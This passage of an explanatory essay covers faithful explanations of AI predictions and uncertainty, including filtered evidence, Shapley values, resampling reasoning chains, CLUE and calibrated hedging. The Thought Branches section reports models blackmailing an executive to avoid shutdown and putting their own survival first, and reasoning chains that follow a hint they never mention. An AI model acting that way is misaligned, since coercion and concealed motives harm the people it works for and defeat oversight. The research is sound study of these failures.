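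The effect can be large. Suppose that the electoral roll shrinks in 30% of growing towns and 60% of other towns, and that bus journeys fall in 20% of growing towns and 60% of others, which gives the likelihood ratios of 1/2 and 1/3. The model had an even chance of finding each figure, and the writer mentions every figure it found that supports growth and omits the rest. In a growing town, the reader would hear nothing about the roll 65% of the time, because there is a 50% chance that the model didn't find the figure and a 15% chance that it found a shrinking roll. In other towns, she would hear nothing 80% of the time. Hearing nothing about the roll therefore multiplies her odds that the town is growing by 0.65/0.80, or about 0.81, whereas learning that it had shrunk would multiply them by 1/2. For the buses, the factor is 0.75 instead of 1/3.

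This leaves her at about 7 to 1, or 88%. She knows the writer's motive and makes no errors in reasoning, but she is still far more confident than the model was. Her 88% is correct on average because it also covers towns where the model found nothing about the roll or the buses, and where 92% would have been right. A writer who leaves out unfavourable evidence benefits because she can't tell whether he has left any out.

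A length limit also gives writers an excuse to omit evidence. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a fixed number of facts. The salesman reports the best ones, and she can conclude only that the rest are no better than the worst one he reported. Similarly, if an explanation has room for two reasons and gives likelihood ratios of 4 and 3, the reader learns that every other ratio is at most 3. The omitted evidence could further support the claim or count strongly against it.

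An explanation can reduce this problem by stating how much evidence there was. One sentence, such as "The model read four pieces of evidence, two of which favoured growth", is enough to show that the list of favourable facts is incomplete. It doesn't show how strong the other two were, so the reader still needs their weights or the model's probability.

### Choosing what to investigate

Someone who reports every result can still persuade selectively by choosing which questions to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report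 the full outcome.

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, she convicts only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge sees that a defendant in this group is as likely to be guilty as not, and convicts all 60. The other 40 are certainly innocent, and she acquits them.

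The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and her beliefs are calibrated. Averaged over all 100 cases, her probability of guilt is still 30%, because 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. But she makes the right decision in only 70 cases, the same number as if she acquitted everyone. The prosecutor gains because a probability of 50% is enough for her to convict.

A developer could do something similar by choosing which databases a claim-checking model searches. The model might then report everything it found, with an accurate probability, and still reach the developer's preferred verdict more often than it would with a better search. A faithful explanation of that verdict would describe the model correctly, but it would reveal the bias in the search only if it also listed which databases the model had and hadn't searched.

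How often the judge convicts reveals little about how many defendants are guilty. In a variant from *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the prosecutor doesn't know the rate of guilt, only that the judge convicts 40% of defendants. If every convicted defendant was 50% likely to be guilty and every acquitted defendant was certainly innocent, 20% of all defendants are guilty. If instead every convicted defendant was certainly guilty and every acquitted defendant was almost 50% likely to be guilty, the figure is close to 70%. Likewise, the share of claims that a model calls true doesn't show how strong its evidence usually is.

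### How much a one-sided case is worth

Filtered evidence still has some value. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) points out that it is often difficult to make a convincing case for a false claim. If a skilled arguer could make one for 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, hearing such a case should multiply the odds that the claim is true by 1.5, raising a 50% probability to 60%. A case is weaker evidence if it would be easy to make for a false claim. If a language model could argue equally well for either verdict, the factor would be close to 1, so its argument would provide almost no evidence about the town.

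Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome facts, because selected facts are still evidence. His warning to be suspicious is mainly for someone who is hearing about a question for the first time and from only one side. People who already know a subject well have usually heard the other side's evidence, so a one-sided argument gives them little reason to suspect that more is hidden.

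The blog post *Against the Bottom Line* objects that people can't avoid starting from a conclusion, because an argument without one has no direction. Commenters reply that this does no harm if people are willing to change the conclusion when the evidence goes against it. One also notes that a mathematical proof is no less correct because someone set out to find it. The evidence about the town differs from a proof because further facts can always change the odds.

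Correcting for a filter also requires knowing how it works. The calculations above assumed that the reader knew the writer's motive, his rule for choosing facts, and how likely he was to have each one. In practice, she has to infer these from the statements he selected. In the worst case, working out exactly why he made one statement would require knowing everything he will say later. Approximations may be good enough in simple cases, but the writer could spare her this work by including the other side's evidence. Experiments are needed to find out how far real readers make such corrections.

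### Two opposed advocates

Courts deal with filtered evidence by hearing both sides. An advocate arguing that the town grew will mention the school and the water company, and one arguing that it didn't will mention the electoral roll and the buses. The reader gets all four pieces of evidence and can multiply them to reach 67%, without guessing what either advocate concealed. Yudkowsky considers two clever arguers almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question has only two sides, but is less hopeful about questions with many sides.

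Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition of this kind, because she can infer what a single speaker is hiding. Competition isn't generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, but if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even remove her need for background knowledge and strategic reasoning. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, a central condition in that work is that for each possible state of the world, some speaker wants it known.

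The town meets this condition as long as both advocates have all the evidence. A model with five possible verdicts might not, since two advocates could agree to ignore evidence for a third verdict that neither wants. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, one speaker's disclosure can discourage another's, and adding speakers can leave the listener worse off.

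Two model-written justifications, one for each verdict, could therefore give a reader most of the relevant evidence about the town, but they wouldn't show her how the model weighed it. Each would also present its side as strongly as possible, so she would have to judge for herself whether the fall in bus journeys mattered more than the new water connections.

### Feature attributions

Leaving out unfavourable reasons causes the same error when the reasons are given as numerical scores. A *feature attribution* scores each part of a model's input by how much it raised or lowered the output. One widely used kind is the *Shapley value*, originally a way to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. The popular explanation tool SHAP is based on it.

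To calculate Shapley values for the town, imagine giving the model the four pieces of evidence one at a time. If they arrive in the order of the table above, enrolment raises the probability from 50% to 80%, the water connections raise it to 92%, the electoral roll lowers it to 86%, and the buses lower it to 67%. In a different order, the individual changes would be different. A piece of evidence's Shapley value is its average change over all 24 possible orders:

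| Evidence | Shapley value, in percentage points | Weight, in decibans |
|---|---|---|
| School enrolment rose | +30 | +6.0 |
| The water company connected more homes | +23 | +4.8 |
| The electoral roll got shorter | −14 | −3.0 |
| Bus journeys fell | −22 | −4.8 |
| Total | +17 | +3.0 |

The four changes take the model's output from 50% to 67% in any order, so they always add up to 17 points, and so do their averages. Shapley values are therefore additive, meaning the starting value plus all the Shapley values equals the model's output.

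The values add up to the model's prediction only if the negative ones are included. A chart with just the two positive values would imply a probability of 50 + 30 + 23, or 103%. With only those two pieces of evidence, the model would output 92%, so the positive values also don't describe what the model would do without the others.

Good argued against measuring evidence by changes in probability, citing a similar impossibility. A rise from 50% to 75% and a rise from 75% to 100% are both 25 points, but the second requires conclusive evidence, and a 25-point rise from 90% is impossible. For the example in the table, Shapley values calculated on the log-odds instead of the probability equal the weights of evidence in the last column. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues find that their method is equivalent to tools such as SHAP for some simple classifiers, but not in general.

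Even a neutral-looking rule for shortening the list can make it one-sided. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest that, when there are many features, the display could show only those whose weight exceeds a threshold in either direction. Suppose one feature has a weight of +10 decibans and seven others have a weight of −1 each. A threshold of 2 would leave only the favourable feature, so a reader would infer odds of 10 to 1 when the model's actual odds are 2 to 1. Adding a bar of −7 for "all other features" would restore the correct total.

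## Showing the alternatives and the sources of doubt

Balanced reasons show how the model weighed the evidence, but a reader may also want to know what else it could have answered and where its uncertainty came from. The alternative is obvious when there are only two labels, but not when the question is open-ended. A language model asked for the main city of France might answer Paris on most runs and Marseille or Toulouse on others. An explanation that gives only "Paris" and "75%" omits the other two cities.

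### Summarising the possible answers

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) ask in *Self-reflective Uncertainties* whether a short text can describe a model's whole answer distribution. For the French question, such a text would put Paris at 75% and name Marseille and Toulouse as the other possibilities. It should include every answer the model might well give, leave out any it wouldn't, and keep the proportions right.

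They define an ideal summary using *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces the entropy of another. Let A₁ to A_N be answers sampled from the model, S a summary of them, and B the next answer the model gives. The summary is ideal if

> I(A₁, …, A_N; B) = I(S; B)

In other words, the summary helps to predict the next answer exactly as much as the samples do. For a summary written only from the samples, this is equivalent to saying that both lead to the same prediction:

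> p(B | A₁, …, A_N) = p(B | S)

Suppose 34 of 50 sampled answers about the town are "true". Someone who has read all 50 would expect about a 68% chance that the next answer is "true". The summary "The model answers 'true' about two times in three" leads to nearly the same expectation. The summary "The town grew" gives the most common answer but doesn't lead to that expectation.

Comparing predictions of whole answers is difficult, so Kirchhof and colleagues' metric, SelfReflect, compares predictions of single words:

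1. Sample a new answer from the model and hide one word.
2. Give a second language model the question, the rest of the answer and the summary, and record the probabilities it assigns to the hidden word.
3. Repeat this with 50 sampled answers in place of the summary.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities, and average it over many words, answers and questions.

Lower scores are better. Suppose the hidden word is "grew" in "The town grew". After seeing the samples, the second model might put 68% on "grew" and 32% on "shrank". After seeing only the summary "The town grew", it might put 100% on "grew". The metric uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the minimum total of probability moved times distance moved needed to turn one distribution into the other. If any two different words are one unit apart, the distance here is 0.32.

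To validate the metric, Kirchhof and colleagues gave it pairs of summaries in which one summary had a known fault. For comparison, they asked a language model to rate the summaries directly.

| Fault in the worse summary | SelfReflect preferred the better one | Language-model rating preferred the better one |
|---|---|---|
| Altered key facts | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Left out some possibilities and details | 94.2% | 47.9% |
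| Gave only the most common answer | 95.0% | 24.8% |
| Listed the answers without their likelihoods | 74.4% | 33.9% |

The direct ratings detected false statements but were poor at detecting omissions, which are the typical fault of a justification. SelfReflect also agreed with the majority of five human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with each other (0.69 against 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). It is noisier on individual questions, and the direct ratings were more accurate at ranking summaries question by question when the summaries covered multiple-choice answers and contained exact percentages. SelfReflect is therefore better suited to comparing methods over many questions than to certifying a single explanation.

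Kirchhof and colleagues then used the metric to test 20 models on three sets of factual questions. This table gives the scores of four of them, in thousandths:

| Model | Ordinary answer | Summary written unaided | Summary of 20 of its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 84 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 | 96 | 87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 96 |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 93 | 96 | 85 |

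Asking a model to summarise all its possible answers usually gave a worse account of its distribution than taking its ordinary answer. This is partly because an ordinary answer is a perfect summary when the model always gives the same one, as Qwen2.5 72B did on half the questions. When that model reasoned about the possibilities before summarising them, its summary offered several answers on 36% of questions even though its samples agreed on one. The ordinary answer left out real alternatives on 46% of questions.

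An account of a model's doubt can also be plausible but unfaithful. A model asked for alternatives can list answers that a sensible person might consider, even if it would never give them itself. Showing the model a set of its own answers largely fixes this. In one comparison, summaries of Qwen2.5 72B's sampled answers scored 88 when the model wrote them and 90 when people did.

The newest models in these tests, from 2025, had the same trouble as the older ones, and larger models weren't clearly better. Much stronger models have appeared since. Smolin and Wilder found that the best models' stated probabilities predict their decisions, which gives some reason to expect improvement. But stating one probability for a yes-or-no question is easier than listing the answers to an open question in the right proportions, so their result doesn't settle whether current models can do the latter without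 samples.

Sampling 20 answers and summarising them took about 4.5 seconds per question, compared with 1.6 seconds for an ordinary answer. Checking the summaries takes far more computation, since scoring 1,000 questions took 67 minutes on eight high-end processors. The score also means little without a baseline, and it is not adjusted for length. A summary that listed all 50 samples would probably score extremely well but be useless to a reader, so Kirchhof and colleagues recommend reporting summary length alongside the score.

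### Resampling the reasoning

A summary of the final answers doesn't show how the model reached them. A reader normally sees one chain of thought, but the model could have written many others. One run about the town might start with school enrolment and end in "true", while another might start with the electoral roll and end in "false". Someone who read only the first might think the model had hardly any doubt.

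Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single chain is therefore not enough to show what caused an answer. Their method is to cut a chain at a chosen sentence, let the model write a new continuation many times, and compare how the continuations end. To measure the importance of a sentence, they compare runs that keep it with runs in which the model wrote something different in its place:

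> importance = Σ P(a) log (P(a) / Q(a))

Here P(a) is the share of runs ending in answer a when a different sentence replaced the original, Q(a) is the share when the original stayed, and the sum is over all answers. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the sentence makes no difference. Suppose 90% of runs about the town end in "true" after "Enrolment is the most reliable sign here", but only 55% do after a different sentence. The importance is about 0.41, using natural logarithms. If the shares were 53% and 50% instead, it would be about 0.002.

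Removing a sentence once may not be enough, because models often repeat its content later. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until the content no longer reappears, and they call the number of attempts this takes the sentence's *resilience*. They then recalculate the sentence's importance using only the runs in which the content never reappears.

Macar and colleagues applied this to a scenario in which an AI system learns from company emails that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models sometimes blackmail him, and their reasoning may include statements that their own survival comes first. In four reasoning models, such statements disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan mattered more. Someone who read only one chain of reasoning could easily have taken self-preservation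 to be the motive. Macar and colleagues present this as a null finding about the text, which doesn't rule out a role for self-preservation in the models' internal computation.

They also inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, or sentences from other chains, into the models' reasoning, and the models' behaviour barely changed. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail. A sentence that doesn't fit a model's reasoning may have little effect, so a hand edit that changes nothing is weak evidence that the idea in it is unimportant.

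Resampling can locate the influence of something the reasoning never mentions. Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint made a model more likely to choose a wrong answer, and for each one picked a chain that followed the hint without mentioning it. They gave the model the question without the hint, along with the first few sentences of that chain, and had it finish the reasoning 100 times. The more of the chain they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The word "Wait", which often precedes a change of mind, was 30% less common in hinted chains.

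The reasons in such a chain can move the model towards the answer, but the hint influenced which reasons the model wrote, so the chain resembles filtered evidence. A faithful explanation would have to mention the hint as well as the reasons. Checking each sentence for a lie would not reveal the hint.

A hiring example shows the same thing with a bias instead of a hint. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for names suggesting different genders and ethnicities. Sentences calling the candidate overqualified made a rejection more likely. The model wrote some kinds of sentence more often for Black women than for white men, and these differences in frequency correlated modestly (0.25) with the sentences' effects on the decision. In a separate statistical analysis, the sentences that appeared accounted for an average of about 78% of the names' effect.

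The main drawback of resampling is the amount of computation it takes. Resampling each sentence of a 50-sentence chain 100 times takes 5,000 continuations, so Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring. Resampling also can't show which sentences mattered if every continuation gives the same answer, so it works best when the model is unsure.

### Following the answer distribution as reasoning proceeds

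A cheaper use of resampling is to check at regular intervals which answers are still possible. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, stop a chain of thought every 16 tokens and have the model complete it 16 times. The share of completions that end in each answer estimates

> pₖ(a) = P(answer = a | question and first k tokens of reasoning)

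The resulting series of distributions is the *answer-distribution trajectory*. In one of their examples, a model first gives 12 the highest probability as the answer to a problem, then later switches to 18. The final answer and the entropy along the way would not show this switch, because entropy does not depend on which answer is most probable.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues measure four aspects of a trajectory. The first, the effective number of answers, is e raised to the power of the entropy, calculated with natural logarithms. It is 1 when the model is certain and about 1.9 for the town. They also count changes in the leading answer, add up how far the distribution moves between checkpoints, and find the point after which one answer keeps at least 80% of the probability until the end.

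These measures can distinguish mistakes that look the same from the output. Sometimes the correct answer did not lead at any checkpoint, and an explanation would have to account for why it never gained support. In other cases the correct answer led at first but the model abandoned it during its reasoning, and an explanation should show where that reasoning went wrong.

Across 16 open models and four sets of maths and science questions, models with similar accuracy had quite different mixtures of these patterns. Chains with similar entropy throughout could also favour different answers. About two thirds of the variation in the effective number of answers was between chains from the same model on the same task. A general description of how a model reasons is therefore a poor substitute for examining the chain behind a particular answer.

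For a chain of K tokens, with N completions every s tokens, the number of completions is

> N × (⌈K / s⌉ + 1)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A 600-token chain needs 624 completions at these settings, and a 10,000-token chain needs about 10,000. Completions from early in a long chain are also longer, so doubling a chain's length roughly quadruples the number of tokens the model has to write.

Sixteen completions give a noisy estimate. Suppose the model's probability of answering "true" stayed at two thirds for the whole chain. "False" would still lead in about 5% of samples of 16, and the two would tie in another 8%. With 39 checkpoints, "true" would fail to lead at about five of them. An explanation that reported each of these as a change in the model's answer would be mistaking sampling noise for a real change. The sampling settings, a temperature of 0.7 with unlikely tokens removed, also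 tend to favour the leading answer.

A trajectory also doesn't show why the probabilities changed. It can show that the probability of "true" jumped between two checkpoints, and someone could then resample the sentences in between to find which one caused the jump. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues say it is still an open question whether trajectories have practical benefits.

### Finding the evidence behind the doubt

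Neither a list of alternatives nor a trajectory shows what in the input made the model unsure. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren et al., 2025) addresses this with CLUE ("Conflict- & Agreement-aware Language-model Uncertainty Explanations"), a method for language models that judge whether several pieces of evidence support a claim, refute it or do neither.

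CLUE first calculates the entropy of the model's probabilities for these three verdicts. It then looks for pairs of passages that were important to the verdict, using the model's *attention*, a set of weights that control how much each token draws on the others. It forms these pairs by grouping words that are strongly connected in the part of the final layer's attention that matters most to the answer. The two passages can come from the claim and the evidence, or from different pieces of evidence. Another language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.

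Finally, the model receives the three most important pairs with their labels, states its verdict and explains how the pairs affect its confidence. For the town, the explanation might read:

> The rise in school enrolment agrees with the claim, which makes "true" more likely. The shorter electoral roll conflicts with both the claim and the enrolment figure, which leaves the verdict uncertain.

A second version of CLUE also steers the model's attention towards the chosen passages. In 100 selected parts of the attention mechanism, it reduces the weight on all other words to 1% of its normal value before rescaling.

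### Measuring faithfulness to uncertainty

To test whether such explanations are faithful, Sun and colleagues adapted the Correlational Counterfactual Test, which checks whether explanations mention the words that shift a model's probabilities most. Their version, Entropy-CCT, replaces the shift in probabilities with the change in entropy. If u(X) is the model's entropy on the original input and u(X′) its entropy after the insertion of a random adjective or adverb, then

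> Δu = |u(X) − u(X′)|
>
> Entropy-CCT = (mean Δu if mentioned − mean Δu if not mentioned) / (standard deviation of Δu) × √(mn) / (m + n)

with m and n as in the original test. A positive score means that explanations tend to mention the words with larger effects on the model's uncertainty.

Changing the measure can change which evidence counts as important. The original version of the town, in which enrolment is by far the strongest evidence, illustrates this:

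| Deleted evidence | Probability of "true" without it | Shift in probability | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School enrolment rose | 25% | 42 points | 0.11 bits |
| The water company connected more homes | 60% | 7 points | 0.05 bits |
| The electoral roll got shorter | 80% | 13 points | 0.20 bits |
| Bus journeys fell | 80% | 13 points | 0.20 bits |

Enrolment affects the verdict most, but deleting it only turns a fairly unsure "true" into a somewhat surer "false". The electoral roll and the buses affect the doubt more. Explanations of the verdict and the doubt in the same prediction can therefore differ in emphasis.

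However, Entropy-CCT misses changes that reverse the verdict but leave the entropy the same. If an inserted word moved the model from 67% on "true" to 67% on "false", Entropy-CCT would measure no effect, while the original test would measure a shift of a third. An explanation meant to cover both the verdict and the doubt should ideally be evaluated with both tests.

Sun and colleagues compared CLUE with simply prompting the model to find the three most influential pairs of passages itself. They used 600 claims from each of two datasets, HealthVer (health claims) and DRUID (claims closer to everyday fact-checking), with two pieces of evidence per claim.

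| Model | Dataset | Plain prompt | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo 2 13B | HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| OLMo 2 13B | DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma 2 9B | HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Gemma 2 9B | DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

With the plain prompt, every score was negative, so the explanations were slightly less likely to mention a word if it had a large effect on the model's uncertainty. CLUE raised the scores to zero or a little above. As with SelfReflect, the models did badly when they had to work out their own uncertainty and better when they were given measurements of it.

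The scores aren't negative in every set-up. With three pieces of evidence, Qwen scored 0.08 on HealthVer with the plain prompt and 0.13 with CLUE and steering. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored 0.12 and 0.18. Its plain-prompt score was higher than any of the other three models achieved with CLUE on two pieces of evidence, so newer models may need CLUE less.

All these correlations are small. Even at 0.18, mentions account for only about 3% of the variation in the effects on uncertainty. Sun and colleagues report that four of the six scores for CLUE with steering are statistically significant, but they treat 12 insertions into the same claim as 12 independent observations, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

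Twelve participants also ranked three explanations, a plain one and one from each of the two versions of CLUE. They put a CLUE explanation first 68% of the time for overall quality and 73% for helpfulness. Because two of the three explanations came from CLUE, random ranking would have put one of them first 67% of the time, so the result for overall quality is no better than chance. Agreement between participants was mostly low.

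CLUE takes less time and money than resampling. It adds about two seconds to the 15 that a plain explanation takes, plus about a third of a cent per claim for GPT-4o. But it requires access to the model's internal computations, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. Its intermediate steps also introduce errors. When Sun and colleagues inspected 150 pairs of passages, 35 contained a fragment such as "D" instead of "vitamin D", and GPT-4o had mislabelled 21. Thirteen of the mislabelled pairs ended up in explanations. Even with steering, the explanations in the main experiments mentioned at most 44% of the pairs that the models received.

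CLUE explains only doubt that comes from the evidence given to the model. If the model assigned 67% to "true" because it had seen few similar towns in training, CLUE would still give three pairs of passages as the reason. The explanation might describe a real conflict in the evidence and still misidentify the source of the doubt.

### The earlier method called CLUE

An unrelated method for explaining uncertainty has the same name. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) introduced "Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations" for models that work with tables or images. The method finds a small, realistic change to an input that would make the model confident. For the town, it might show that the model would have been nearly sure if the electoral roll had shrunk by 0.5% instead of 3%.

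The method searches for an input that keeps two quantities low at once:

> L(z) = H(y | x(z)) + d(x(z), x₀)

H is the model's uncertainty about the new input x(z), and d is the distance between that input and the original, x₀. The search alters z, a short code that a second model, trained on the same kind of data, turns into a realistic input. Altering the input directly can produce nonsense, such as telling a loan applicant that she would have succeeded at age −10. Given an ambiguous handwritten digit, the method may return a clearer version with the lower part corrected.

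Unlike the fact-checking method, it can also reveal doubt that comes from a lack of similar training cases, because the search moves an unusual input towards more familiar ones. Antorán and colleagues report that the explanations helped practitioners predict which new inputs would make the model uncertain. The method requires an uncertainty estimate that changes smoothly with the input, and its explanations are only as realistic as the second model allows. Several changes may also be equally good, with some of them useless to the person concerned. The follow-up paper *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) therefore generates a set of alternatives for each input, and a summary for auditing the whole model.

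Antorán and colleagues recommend explaining the prediction when the model is confident and only the uncertainty when it isn't, since an uncertain prediction may depend on accidents of training such as the model's random initialization. This is sensible when the doubt comes from missing data. When the evidence conflicts, as it does for the town, an explanation can cover both, because the same four pieces of evidence account for the lean towards "true" and the doubt.

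### How certain the explanation itself is

The figures in an explanation can be uncertain as well. Suppose that a language model answers "true" in 34 of 50 runs with the enrolment figure and in 12 of 50 without it. The estimated effect of enrolment is 44 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 18, so enrolment clearly influences the answer, though the size of the effect is uncertain. If the model answers "true" in 30 of 50 runs without the water connections, their estimated effect is 8 points with a margin of 19, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they mattered at all. Reducing that margin to 7 points would take about 360 runs of each kind.

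More runs can't help with another difficulty, which is that equally accurate models may use different evidence. If school enrolment and water connections nearly always rise together, one model may rely on the first and another on the second. Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, construct intervals for feature attributions that take this into account. Each interval should contain the attribution belonging to the best possible model, f*, with a chosen probability such as 95%:

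> P(φ(f*) ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α

Here φ is the method of attribution, C is the interval and α is the accepted risk of error, such as 5%. In an experiment with artificial data, where the true attributions were known, Marx and colleagues used three features, two of them almost perfectly correlated. They compared three kinds of interval with the simple approach of fitting many models to the data and seeing how much their attributions vary:

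| Method | Intervals containing the true value | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Simple refitting | 51% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |

The simple approach gives narrow intervals that miss the true value about half the time. The frequentist method takes the most extreme attributions among all models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. It requires no assumptions about which models are likely beforehand, but its intervals are so wide that they may not be very informative. The Bayesian method samples models in proportion to how plausible they are given the data and a prior, and uses the spread of their attributions. Exact sampling takes too much computation for large neural networks.

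The conformal method avoids that step by creating cases in which the right attribution is known. It draws a model from the prior, uses it to label the real inputs, trains a new model on those labels and measures how far the new model's attribution is from the first model's. Repeating this shows how large such errors tend to be. The method requires training many extra models, 100 in some experiments, which would be impractical for a large language model.

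The Bayesian and conformal intervals also depend on the prior. When Marx and colleagues gave the prior the wrong mean, the Bayesian intervals contained the true value only 75% of the time, while the conformal ones became slightly wider and contained it 99% of the time. On real data, the method sometimes identified the important features clearly, such as weight and horsepower in a dataset on cars' fuel consumption. On a protein dataset, the intervals were too wide to determine which features mattered more.

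These intervals describe the best possible model, not the one that made the prediction. If the interval for school enrolment is wide, a reader should hesitate to conclude that enrolment is a good sign of population growth, and a justification that relies on that conclusion is weaker. The statement that enrolment raised this model's prediction from 25% to 67% can still be exactly right.

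## Matching the wording to the model's confidence

An explanation can give the right reasons and figures and still misrepresent the model by sounding too sure. "The town grew" and "The town probably grew" express the same claim, but only the second shows that the model was uncertain. A user who never sees a probability can judge the model's confidence only from the wording.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to measure how well the wording fits. They split a response into its assertions and give each one two numbers between 0 and 1. *Decisiveness*, D, is how sure the assertion sounds from its wording alone, and C is the model's intrinsic confidence in it. The faithfulness of a response with n assertions is 1 minus the average gap between the two:

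> F = 1 − (1/n) Σ |D(a) − C(a)|

Scoring each assertion separately allows for responses that are sure of one thing and unsure of another, such as that Barack Obama is a politician and that he was born in 1961. The answer about the town contains only one assertion, and the model's confidence in it is 0.67:

| Wording | Heard as | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| "The town definitely grew" | 0.95 | 0.72 |
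| "The town probably grew" | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| "The town may have grown" | 0.40 | 0.73 |

Hedging too much lowers the score just as hedging too little does.

To estimate C, Yona and her co-authors sample 20 more answers to the same question and take the share that don't contradict the assertion. "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" count as agreement about Obama's birthplace because they don't contradict each other, whereas semantic entropy separates them because it groups only answers that imply each other. A refusal to answer doesn't contradict anything either, so a model that said "true" once and declined on the other 20 runs would wrongly count as fully confident. Twenty samples also give a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.1 for the town.

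### How sure a sentence sounds

The decisiveness of an assertion is the probability a reader would give it after seeing only the response. Asking people about every sentence would take too long, so researchers have a second language model judge decisiveness, guided by a few scored examples. In the 2024 instructions, an answer that begins with "I think" scores 0.8. Another answer says that something happened in either the first or the second episode of a television season, and each episode scores 0.5. Naming an alternative therefore lowers decisiveness even without a hedging word.

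The earliest faithfulness scores are probably the least dependable, because the first judge may not have been very good. Yona and colleagues compared its scores with a survey of the probabilities people attach to phrases such as "highly likely" and found general agreement. But a similar check on 300 answers in *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of only 0.21 for the original set-up, against 0.67 for the paper's own. The judge that Gani and colleagues used in 2026 reached 0.88 on short answers and 0.63 on longer texts.

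People also hear the same word differently, which a better judge can't fix. The 0.70 for "The town probably grew" is a typical reading. The sentence's faithfulness is 0.83 for someone who hears "probably" as 0.5, and 0.77 for someone who hears it as 0.9. Context matters too. In the survey, "likely" and "probably" are both at about 0.7. But among the examples that Gani and colleagues gave their judge, a sentence saying that someone was "probably" born in a certain town scores 0.69, while one saying that certain biological losses "are likely to play key roles" in evolution scores 0.27. A figure, as in "The model put 67% on 'true'", leaves less room for this variation because every reader gets the same number, even if they interpret it differently.

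### Averaging over confidence levels

A simple average of faithfulness scores would be a poor way to compare models. Suppose two models always sound completely certain, but one has an average confidence of 0.9 and the other 0.6. Their average scores would also be 0.9 and 0.6, even though neither model's wording varies with its confidence.

Yona and her co-authors therefore sort answers into ten bins by confidence, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1, average the scores within each bin, and then average the ten results. They call this *conditional mean faithful generation*, or cMFG. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5 whatever its usual confidence, because its score in each bin equals its confidence there, and the ten bins average 0.5. Researchers therefore treat 0.5 as the score of wording that ignores confidence.

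But 0.5 is not the only score that such wording can get. If every answer makes a single assertion and sounds equally sure, at level d, the formula gives

> cMFG = 1 − (d² + (1 − d)²) / 2

| Wording | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always heard as 1 | 0.50 |
| Always heard as 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Always heard as 0.7 | 0.71 |
| Always heard as 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Heard as a random level, evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.67 |
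| Always matches the model's confidence | 1.00 |

Uniform hedging doesn't help readers tell which answers to trust, even when it is calibrated. Yona and colleagues (2026) imagined a model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. If its wording always sounded 60% sure, its cMFG would be 0.74, higher than most real models achieve.

A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 may therefore mean only that a model has started to hedge more. Ruling this out requires checking whether the model hedges more when it is less confident. The 2024 paper plots this relationship for two of its best-scoring combinations of model and instruction, and the correlation is weak.

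### How well models match their words to their confidence

Without special instructions, the five Gemini and GPT models in the 2024 tests scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on two sets of factual questions. Their answers expressed no uncertainty, even where sampled answers to the same question conflicted. Asking for hedges raised some models' scores, but not reliably. Gemini Ultra scored 0.70 on one set when asked to hedge, but only 0.53 when the instruction also included worked examples based on its own answers. Adding examples based on GPT-4's answers raised that model's score from 0.58 to 0.63.

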